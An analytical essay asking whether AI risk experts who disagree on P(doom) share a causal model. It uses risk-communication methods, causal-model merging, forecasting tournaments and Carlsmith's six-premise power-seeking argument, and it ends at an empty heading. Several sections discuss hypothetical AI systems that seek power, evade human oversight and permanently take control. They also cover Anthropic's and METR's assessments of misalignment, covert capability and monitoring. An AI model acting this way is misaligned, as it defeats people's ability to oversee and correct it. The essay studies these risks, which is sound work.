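# Do AI risk experts who disagree on probabilities share a causal model?

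## The question and the method it comes from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who work on the subject estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, which they call P(doom). Their estimates differ enormously. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, considers it effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

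A single probability leaves out the reasoning behind it. Someone who answers "10%" presumably has a view on whether companies will build systems that outperform people, and on what those systems would then do. A causal model lays out such a view as a set of factors and the influences between them, usually drawn as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Two experts can give the same probability for unrelated reasons, or very different probabilities while accepting the same diagram.

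An estimate of P(doom) gives a likelihood without a mechanism. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford shows why that matters with the story of a large mainframe company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They gave little thought to whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them much.

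Do experts who disagree about how likely AI is to cause harm agree about how it would do so? The answer matters for studies of what the public believes about AI risk, because the standard method begins with an expert account of how the hazard works.

### The mental-models approach

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out that method in their 2001 book *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach*. A mental model, in this literature, is the mix of facts, mistaken assumptions and value judgements through which a person understands how something works. The book starts from the complaint that communicators typically ask technical experts what the public should hear, without finding out what the public already believes. The chapter *Our Mental Models Approach* argues that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but do not yet know.

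Researchers who follow the method first ask which decisions the audience faces and which science bears on them. They then arrange that science in an influence diagram, a set of factors joined by arrows. An arrow means that knowing the first factor should change one's prediction of the second. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff give the example of age and severe COVID-19 in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023). The finished diagram is called the "expert model".

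Next, the researchers interview members of the audience, using open questions that let people answer in their own words. They code the answers against the diagram, marking which of the experts' factors each person mentions, which are missing, and which connections the person gets wrong. If interviewees bring up a relevant factor that the experts' diagram lacks, the researchers add it and, if necessary, recruit a scientist who knows about it. A questionnaire for a larger sample can then show how common each gap or error is. The researchers write a message and test it on readers only after these steps.

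Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from soil into houses and can cause lung cancer, is a good example. Experts in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon, along with workers' exposure to chemicals, at the top of 31 environmental problems. Polls from around the same time showed that the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution, as Ann Bostrom (1997) recounts in *Risk Perceptions*. These rankings show that the two groups disagreed, but not where their reasoning differed. When Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan studied what people believed about radon in the home, they found that people thought it was a long-lasting contaminant, like the material at a toxic waste site. Radon actually decays within days, so a householder who stops more of it from building up has largely solved the problem. A homeowner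 who thinks the house is permanently contaminated has little reason to test it.

The method's record is respectable but thin. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a scoping review, found over 100 papers that applied it, but only 12 of them tested a resulting message against a control. All 12 reported a benefit on at least some measure, most often knowledge, though only five used a randomised design. The review also states the method's underlying assumption that the expert model is technically more accurate than the public's, which hardly anyone would dispute in the case of radon.

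### Nodes, links and parameters

Experts might or might not share a causal model's nodes, links and parameters. A node is one factor or event in the model, such as "radon concentration in the basement" or "AI systems seek power". A link is an arrow showing that one node influences another. A parameter is a number attached to a node or link, usually the probability of an event given the nodes before it.

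Structural disagreement is disagreement over which nodes and links belong in the model, or over which way a link works. If one person thinks airing the basement removes the radon problem and another thinks it makes no difference, they disagree about structure. Parametric disagreement is disagreement over the numbers in a model when both sides accept its nodes and links. If two engineers agree that airing helps, but one expects it to cut the radon concentration by 30% and the other by 80%, they disagree only about a parameter.

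Parametric disagreement alone can produce very large gaps between estimates. Suppose two experts accept the same four steps to catastrophe: someone builds AI systems more capable than people, the systems seek power, safeguards fail, and humanity never regains control. Both give the first step 90%. One gives each later step 50%, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11%. The other gives each later step 10% and gets 0.09%. Their answers differ by a factor of 125, even though a researcher could code interviews with both experts using the same causal diagram.

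### Where AI catastrophe strains the method

No single expert has to hold the whole expert model. According to the book's chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, drawing it up can be a creative act that forces the participants to think systematically about their own field. Combining experts' views works well when they know different things. For example, a geologist can explain how radon moves through soil and an epidemiologist can explain how it affects the lungs, without contradicting each other. But AI experts often disagree about the same step, such as whether advanced systems would have goals at all, so a diagram that merged their views might not match what any of them believes.

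Estimates of P(doom) are also hard to check against evidence. Bostrom distinguishes probabilities based on observed frequencies from subjective ones, which express a person's confidence given what they know. Researchers can count lung cancers but not AI catastrophes, so every estimate of P(doom) is subjective. If the forecast event is everyone's death, waiting for the outcome will not usefully correct the estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added, in remarks Harford quotes, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

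Experts may also be estimating different things. Bostrom pointed out in 1997 that risk assessments diverge when experts disagree about which harms to count, or when some focus on the worst outcome and others on the average loss. AI risk estimates also differ in the harms they count. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a catastrophe more broadly as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Some of the apparent spread in P(doom) therefore comes from the wording of the question.

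### The 2022 tournament and its aftermath

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided part of this problem by asking everyone the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some were experts in fields that bear on existential risk, and others were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions. The organisers wanted to know, among other things, whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

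The AI experts and superforecasters converged little after long debate, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the project. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The table compares the tournament's figures with more recent estimates, including one from a standing panel of experts that the institute surveyed in May and June 2026.

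| Who | Outcome and period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 80,000 Hours |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 80,000 Hours |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median of four AI models, 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
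| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% | Harford |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | human extinction within the next few decades | 25% | Forecasting Research Institute |

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that, across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts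 against a later 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had again underestimated it by more than AI experts had.

The results give only weak support for trusting the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the groups, and participants' short-run accuracy had essentially no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Expecting fast change helped the tournament's domain experts forecast AI progress, but it also led them to expect too much of green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50.

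Benchmark scores could settle only part of the dispute. They are evidence of how quickly AI systems improve, which is one node near the start of most causal accounts of catastrophe, and the experts seem to disagree mainly about what happens later. 80,000 Hours reports that in the institute's research on AI disagreement, which includes a 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned experts, both sides put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%. They disagree about whether change will be gradual or abrupt, how well humanity can coordinate and regulate, and how resilient the world is to shocks. These could all be disagreements about the parameters of a shared model. For example, skeptics who call the world resilient might accept the same diagram as concerned experts but put a low probability on its last arrow. They might equally have in mind a set of nodes that a concerned expert's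 diagram lacks, such as regulators who react to early accidents.

### The hypothesis and how to test it

The hypothesis is that experts share a causal diagram and disagree only about the probabilities in it. If so, researchers can draw a single reference model, the expert causal model they compare lay people's beliefs with, and mark the disputed probabilities on it. An interviewee who left out a node would then be missing something all the experts include, while one who thought a step unlikely would only be taking a side in an expert dispute.

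If experts do not share a causal model, coding interviews against one expert's diagram can mistake disagreement for error. For example, a researcher using a concerned expert's diagram would record an error if an interviewee said that AI systems will always be tools without goals of their own. But when Field surveyed 111 AI experts, 37% agreed with a nearly identical statement. The experts' answers fell into two clusters. People who saw future AIs as tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system. People in the other cluster tended to be concerned about catastrophe and to believe that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced systems. This looks like a disagreement about causal structure, because the "tool" cluster appears to have no place for a node such as "AI systems seek power".

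The survey cannot establish that, however. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and a low score on the one-to-five agreement scale could mean either "this never happens" or "this is improbable". About 63% of respondents had also, at most, heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. An expert who has never considered a node, unlike one who has considered and rejected it, might add it to the diagram after a short conversation.

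Observing how experts respond to each other's models would provide better evidence. The hypothesis would gain support if skeptics assigned low probabilities to the steps in a concerned author's argument without changing the steps themselves. It would also gain support if both sides named the same cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk) and if the same news moved their estimates in the same direction.

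Evidence against the hypothesis would include experts rewriting the steps or refusing to put numbers on them, and one side's account leaving out a factor central to the other's. Disputes over the direction of an effect would also count against it. For instance, some people might hold that releasing AI systems early lowers the risk by giving society time to adapt, and others that it raises the risk by speeding up a race. No choice of probabilities within one side's diagram would then reproduce the other side's view. The result may well be mixed, with agreement on some parts of the diagram and structural disputes on others. In that case, a reference model would have to mark disputed arrows as well as disputed numbers.

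## What it takes for two experts to share a causal model

Experts can share a causal model to different degrees. They may accept the same nodes but connect them differently, or accept the same links but disagree about whether one of them raises or lowers the risk. Even if they agree on all that, they may still disagree about how several causes combine and what probabilities to assign.

### From shared nodes to shared numbers

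Two experts share a node only if they mean the same thing by it. One expert might use "loss of control" to mean that a company cannot shut down a single AI system, and another to mean that humanity permanently loses its say over the future. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) gives conditions under which a policymaker can merge the causal models of several advisers. It assumes that experts who use the same variable mean the same phenomenon, and its method cannot handle cases where they don't.

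They also define a link exactly. An arrow runs from X to Y if there is at least one setting of all the other variables in which changing X changes Y. To see why one setting is enough, suppose Suzy and Billy can each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. Stopping Suzy saves the bottle only if Billy doesn't throw. Her throw therefore influences the bottle, but someone who only looked at cases where Billy also throws would miss the link.

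Many published diagrams also mark each arrow with a plus or a minus sign. Experts who disagree about whether early release of AI systems lowers or raises the risk would both draw an arrow from release to risk, but with opposite signs.

Diagrams rarely show how causes combine. Suppose two experts both draw arrows to catastrophe from misaligned goals and from careless deployment, and both give each cause an independent 10% chance. One thinks a catastrophe needs both causes, and gets 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The other thinks either cause is enough, and gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Their diagrams, signs and probabilities for the two causes are identical, but they would give different advice, because if governments ended careless deployment, the first expert's estimate would fall to zero and the second's only to 10%. For this reason, Alrajeh and colleagues represent an expert's view by a set of equations,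 with one for each variable inside the model that gives its value from the values of the others.

### Where structure shades into numbers

The line between structural and parametric disagreement is less sharp than these examples suggest. In a model with probabilities, the rule for combining two causes is a list of four probabilities: the chance of catastrophe with neither cause, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. An expert who thinks catastrophe requires both causes would set these to 0, 0, 0 and 1. An expert who thinks either cause is enough would set them to 0, 1, 1 and 1. One could therefore describe their dispute as a disagreement about the middle two parameters.

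Sharing a link is also a matter of degree, because an arrow's effect can shrink to zero, which is the same as having no arrow. Imagine three experts who all put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if human oversight of AI systems works. If oversight fails, the first puts the risk at 40%, the second at 1.1% and the third still at 1%. By the formal definition, the first two share a link that the third rejects. In practice, though, the second and third agree, and the first disagrees with both. Researchers drawing a reference model should therefore ask experts how large each effect is, and decide beforehand how small an effect must be to leave out its arrow.

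Giving a node a probability close to zero is also nearly the same as leaving it out. But experts can give the same low probability while believing different things. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI systems never seek power, and thinks that if she is wrong they all will. Another is certain that one system in a hundred seeks power, more or less at random. Both give a 1% chance that the next system will seek power. If it does, the first expert should expect the same of every later system, while the second should stay at 1%. The first is unsure about the structure of the model, whereas the second takes the structure as settled and thinks power-seeking is rare within it. Asking both how they would respond to a particular piece of evidence can reveal this difference.

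### Why filling in a list of premises proves little

A premise chain splits an argument into steps, gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones and multiplies them. If ten experts fill in numbers for the same chain, they might seem to share its structure. In fact they need not agree on any causal claim at all, because of a basic identity in probability theory called the chain rule. For any three events:

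P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds equally well backwards:

P(A and B and C) = P(C) × P(B given C) × P(A given B and C)

Both lines are true whatever A, B and C are, and whether or not any of them causes another.

Suppose a barometer's needle falls on 30% of days, and a storm follows on 60% of those days. The chance of a fall and a storm is then 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Suppose also that storms come on 20% of days, and that the needle fell before 90% of them. The chance is again 18%, this time from 0.2 × 0.9. Someone who gives the first pair of numbers isn't claiming that barometers cause storms.

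The difference appears when someone interferes. If a child pushes the needle down, the chance of a storm stays at 20%, though it is 60% on days when the needle falls by itself. Pushing the needle cuts its connection to air pressure, so its position no longer carries information about the weather. Alrajeh and colleagues model an intervention by replacing the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

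The same applies to a reviewer who assigns probabilities to Joseph Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI, the best-known premise chain in this field. Any set of numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent, so a reviewer who thinks the causes work differently can still assign a probability to every premise. The product of these numbers is only the probability that all six premises are true, so a reviewer might put it at 1% and still put the probability of a catastrophe by some other route at 10%.

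Completed chains provide some evidence about whether reviewers share a causal model. Reviewers who supply numbers presumably find the events clear enough to estimate, which suggests some agreement about the nodes. They may also explain in writing why a number is low, and those explanations can contain causal claims that the numbers lack.

### When two models are compatible

A test of agreement must compare what experts expect to happen under interventions. Alrajeh and colleagues call two models compatible if, for every variable that appears in both, one model's account is at least as detailed as the other's and consistent with it. The more detailed model may include extra steps leading to that variable. But whatever values someone fixes all the other shared variables at, both models must give the same result for that variable.

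The test therefore allows for differences in detail. Suppose one expert draws an arrow straight from "highly capable AI" to "catastrophe", and another inserts "AI systems seek power" between them. If capability affects the outcome only through power-seeking, the second model is a finer version of the first. Now suppose the second expert adds that training methods also influence power-seeking. A change in training could then alter the risk while capability stayed the same. The first expert's model cannot account for this, so the models fail the strict test. Alrajeh and colleagues offer a weaker version, which the models can still pass if the first expert was in effect assuming today's training methods. The two models then agree as long as those methods do not change.

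The three authors take an example from earlier work in which two experts on famine fail even the weaker tests. Both experts think that rainfall affects crop yields and that yields affect famine. Expert 1 thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields, while expert 2 thinks it causes famine directly and does not affect yields. If an aid agency could keep yields steady during a war, expert 1 would expect the war to have no effect on famine, while expert 2 would think it might. No single model can therefore represent both views.

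Compatible models are easy to merge. For each shared variable, the policymaker uses the equation from the more detailed model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model contains no loops and preserves the conclusions of each original, provided that factors only one expert considered stay at their assumed background values. The policymaker can also use the merged model to answer questions that neither expert could answer alone. In their domestic violence example, one expert traces the effect of arrest policy on violence, and of violence on calls to the police and arrests. The other traces the effect of arrests on repeated violence, through formal punishment and through the disapproval of people the offender knows. The merged model connects arrest policy to repeated violence. However, this merge assumes that the two models agree, because the experts supplied only arrows and some signs,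 without the equations needed to check.

Partial agreement is harder to handle. Alrajeh and colleagues built two models from an account of how radicalisation emerges in prisons, one for Pennsylvania and one for Texas. Both include order in the prison as a cause. In the Pennsylvania model, disorder comes from corrupt staff, lax management and prisoners who roam freely. In the Texas model, order depends on how fast the prison population is growing, whether inmates help to keep order and how deprived they feel. Alrajeh and colleagues point out that the experts may not disagree, since each may have looked at different factors. A merged model can list all six causes of order or disorder, but it leaves some outcomes undefined because neither expert has considered what happens when both sets of causes vary.

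A merged diagram of AI risk could easily have the same gap. One expert might list technical reasons why safeguards fail, and another commercial reasons. Combining the two lists in one diagram would not show whether commercial pressure makes a technical flaw more dangerous or adds a separate risk.

When models are incompatible, no merging procedure removes the conflict. Bradley, Dietrich and List earlier proved that no rule for combining causal diagrams can meet a few reasonable-sounding requirements, such as producing no loops and letting no single expert dictate the result. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this result by merging only compatible models and by rejecting part of one requirement as unreasonable. If a dispute concerns only one part of the models, they split each model into smaller ones and merge the parts that agree. The policymaker can then see exactly where the models conflict,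 which a reference model for AI risk would need to show.

Alrajeh and colleagues suggest weighting models that remain incompatible by how much the policymaker trusts each expert. Suppose she has 75% confidence in the first famine expert and 60% in the second, and assumes that whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. The chance that only the first is right is 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.30, and the chance for only the second is 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. They cannot both be right, and the method assumes that at least one is, so the weights become two thirds and one third. These weights help an agency decide where to spend money, but they are much less useful to a researcher who is coding interviews with lay people and needs to know whether leaving out the arrow from conflict to famine counts as a mistake.

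### Experts who considered different factors

A missing arrow can mean that an expert considered an influence and rejected it, or that she never thought about it. The compatibility test treats both as a claim that there is no effect. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, correct this by recording which possible causes of each variable the expert considered.

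Their main example involves two specialists and a chemical reaction. The first studies the reaction itself and has found that it needs at least 9 units of its two ingredients combined if it is freezing, 5 if it is cool and 4 if it is hot. The second studies how one of the ingredients forms and knows that freezing conditions add 2 units of it. She assumes that the reaction always needs 5 units in total, because she never considered whether temperature affects that amount. The two models are incompatible under the earlier test.

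Friedenberg and Halpern let one expert's account of a variable replace another's if she considered every cause the other did and her model can reproduce what the other observed, given suitable background conditions. The reaction specialist meets both requirements, because her model also gives a threshold of 5 units when it is cool. The merged model uses her thresholds and the other specialist's account of how the ingredient forms. If each ingredient starts with 3 units in freezing conditions, the total is 3 + 5, or 8. The other specialist alone would predict a reaction, but the merged model correctly predicts none.

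An expert's diagram may lack the node "AI systems seek power" only because she does not know the argument for it, as Field's survey suggested. Researchers could check whether this is the reason by showing each expert the nodes from the other experts' diagrams and recording which ones she had already considered and left out.

Merging two models without loops can produce a model with a loop, which the method's mathematics does not cover. That could be a problem for AI forecasts, in which progress attracts investment and investment speeds up progress. Modellers can often avoid such loops by giving each variable a date, so that this year's progress affects next year's investment.

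Models can also be too easy to merge. A model in which a single hidden factor determines the outcome can reproduce almost any observation if the factor takes a different value each time. Friedenberg and Halpern measure how many different background conditions such an explanation needs, and suggest that decision-makers reject a merge that needs too many. An expert who attributes every possible outcome to "how hard alignment turns out to be" would be open to the same objection.

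### Asking what happens without oversight

Experts rarely write down equations, but they can answer questions about interventions. Suppose three experts estimate probabilities for the same chain of premises: someone builds AI systems more capable than people, the systems seek power, and they take control permanently.

Expert A gives these steps 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 20%. She has considered human oversight and thinks systems this capable would evade it. Expert B accepts the same links but gives 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05, for a total of 0.2%. He thinks few systems would seek power and that taking over the world is very hard, with or without oversight. Expert C agrees with A that half of such systems would seek power, and that half of those would succeed if nobody intervened. But she thinks oversight stops 99 out of 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed, which reduces the last step from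 0.5 to 0.005 and her total to 0.2%.

Now suppose that oversight disappears.

| Expert | Capable AI | Systems seek power | They take control | Total with oversight | Total without oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 20% |

B and C give the same total but have different causal models, while A and B share a model despite differing by a factor of 100. A survey of P(doom) alone would group B and C as skeptics, even though a plan to cut oversight would alarm C and leave B indifferent.

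A has considered oversight and thinks it useless, so her disagreement with C is structural. If she had never thought about oversight, C could explain her 50% for the last step as a correct estimate for a world without it. A might then accept the extra node, and the gap between their totals could close.

Researchers should ask experts what would happen if something removed oversight and left everything else unchanged. If they instead ask an expert what she would conclude on learning that oversight had ended, she may infer that companies dropped it because they had found their systems safe, and lower her estimate of the risk. Forecasters' answers to conditional questions are similarly ambiguous between correlation and causation.

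A single question may also miss a causal link, as it would with Suzy and Billy. Suppose a fourth expert thinks that oversight and the ability to cut power to data centres would each stop the same 99 attempts in 100. Without oversight, his estimate stays at 0.2%, as B's does. It rises to 20% only without both safeguards, so researchers need to ask about removing them together as well as separately.

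### A real case of agreement for different reasons

In 2026 Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached the same verdict on a risk for different reasons. The risk was misalignment, the possibility that Anthropic's models pursue harmful aims that nobody intended. Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

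Its argument rests on eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. Anthropic supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. In further claims, Anthropic argues that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known kinds of misalignment, or from kinds that appear only in certain situations.

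METR published its assessment that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

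The difference is clear if we imagine an intervention that makes Anthropic's next model far better at covert action but leaves its training and safeguards the same. METR would lose its main reason for calling the risk low. Anthropic would lose one of its claims but could still appeal to the others, if the evidence for them carried over to the new model. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, listing among the limitations of its argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

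Unlike experts B and C, the two organisations still seem to share a causal diagram. Both treat capability, misalignment and safeguards as factors that determine the risk, but they disagree about how strong the evidence is on each. If so, the case fits the hypothesis that experts disagree mainly about parameters.

This is weak support, though, because the reviewers were responding to an argument that Anthropic had already divided into claims. They might have drawn a different diagram if they had started from scratch. Jurkovic and colleagues also describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

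METR had much more access for a second assessment, which covered the risks from AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This dispute is about the current value of one node, so two experts could have it even if they agreed on every arrow.

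## One argument, many numbers: Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the case for AI catastrophe into six premises, partly so that people who disagree about the risk can see which step they disagree about, and gives each premise a probability. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI safety. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters later gave their own probabilities, so one can compare their views step by step.

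### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. A planning system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A strategically aware system's model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but models only the board, so it isn't strategically aware.

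Carlsmith mainly worries that such systems would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. Each premise in the table assumes that all earlier ones are true. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that point.

| Premise | Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
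| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
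| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The incentives premise can hold even if nobody wants strategic awareness for its own sake. If people buy tables, and a company can only make flammable ones, the company has an incentive to make flammable tables. Similarly, training might produce planning systems even if developers don't set out to build them. Carlsmith's 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the work instead.

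The alignment premise compares the difficulty of two tasks, so it can be false even if alignment is hard. For example, testing might expose most misaligned systems, leaving few that anyone would want to deploy. Developers could also make a system with imperfect objectives safe in practice by limiting its capabilities or the situations it faces.

A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thinks a world that had suffered this much from misaligned AI would be in serious trouble, but that it might still contain the problem through product recalls, new laws or international agreements. He therefore puts the chance of disempowerment in such a world at only 40%.

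Carlsmith was unsure of all these numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so even one person using one set of premises can produce a forty-fold range. He also treats the product as a lower bound, because AI systems might take power without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

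In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new numbers for the separate premises. Raising the timelines premise to 100% would increase the product only to 7.9%, so he probably became more pessimistic about at least one later premise too.

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews, so the reviewers aren't a random sample of experts. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects them, except one by an academic economist who declined to make it public. Some differences over timelines may reflect when people answered. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his views as of July 2021, while Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

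Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel both gave long answers to a form called *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and Carlsmith wrote replies between their answers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares instead used a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. It drops the incentives premise and combines the last three premises into one. Carlsmith's own probabilities for its three premises are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%.

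The table lists the reviewers from the highest stated total to the lowest. The product column multiplies each person's numbers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
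| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
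| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 (academic computer scientist) | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Apart from the two with the lowest totals, the reviewers differ from one another by less than a factor of ten on every premise. The remaining totals still range from 0.4% to above 77%, a roughly 190-fold difference. Most of the reviewers could therefore disagree this much while accepting the same diagram.

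Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070, but he thinks misaligned ones would almost certainly do great damage if deployed. The anonymous reviewer thinks APS systems are very likely by then, but gives deployed misaligned ones only a 10% chance of doing that much damage. If someone built an APS system tomorrow and the other numbers stayed the same, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's would rise only to 2.5%.

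In practice the other numbers might change too. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. For him, timing affects humanity's odds as well as whether the danger arrives before the deadline. A reference model would need an arrow from the date of advanced AI to the chance of surviving it, which the list of premises doesn't show.

### The two-million-fold gap

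Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and the philosopher David Thorstad differ far more than most pairs of reviewers. The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is about two million times that of Thorstad's. But they nearly agree on the timelines premise (77% and 75%), and both give the final premise 98%.

Because the premises are multiplied together, the ratio between Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's totals is the product of their ratios on each premise. Kokotajlo's number is 4.5 times Thorstad's for incentives, 3 times for high-impact failures, 750 times for alignment difficulty (75% against 0.1%) and 190 times for disempowerment (95% against 0.5%). Their totals differ by 6.3 orders of magnitude. Alignment difficulty accounts for 2.9 of these and disempowerment for 2.3, which together is about four fifths of the gap. If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's numbers for these two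 premises and kept the rest of his own, his total would be about 3%.

Their comments help explain these numbers. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the basis of Carlsmith's worry about power-seeking. He also doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. Kokotajlo expects alignment to be difficult and civilisation's response to be inadequate. He notes that much optimism depends on "warning shots", smaller accidents that alert people to the danger in time, and thinks suitable warnings could fail to come in many ways.

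Thorstad's probability of 0.1% nearly rules out the alignment step. Yet he gives high-impact failures 30% if the earlier premises hold, which is lower than Carlsmith's number but still substantial. He seems to think that misaligned systems could do enormous damage, but that developers would hardly ever face the problem that leads them to deploy such systems. If so, he disagrees with Carlsmith about one part of the model, although we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether he accepts the causal links in the rest.

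### Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner

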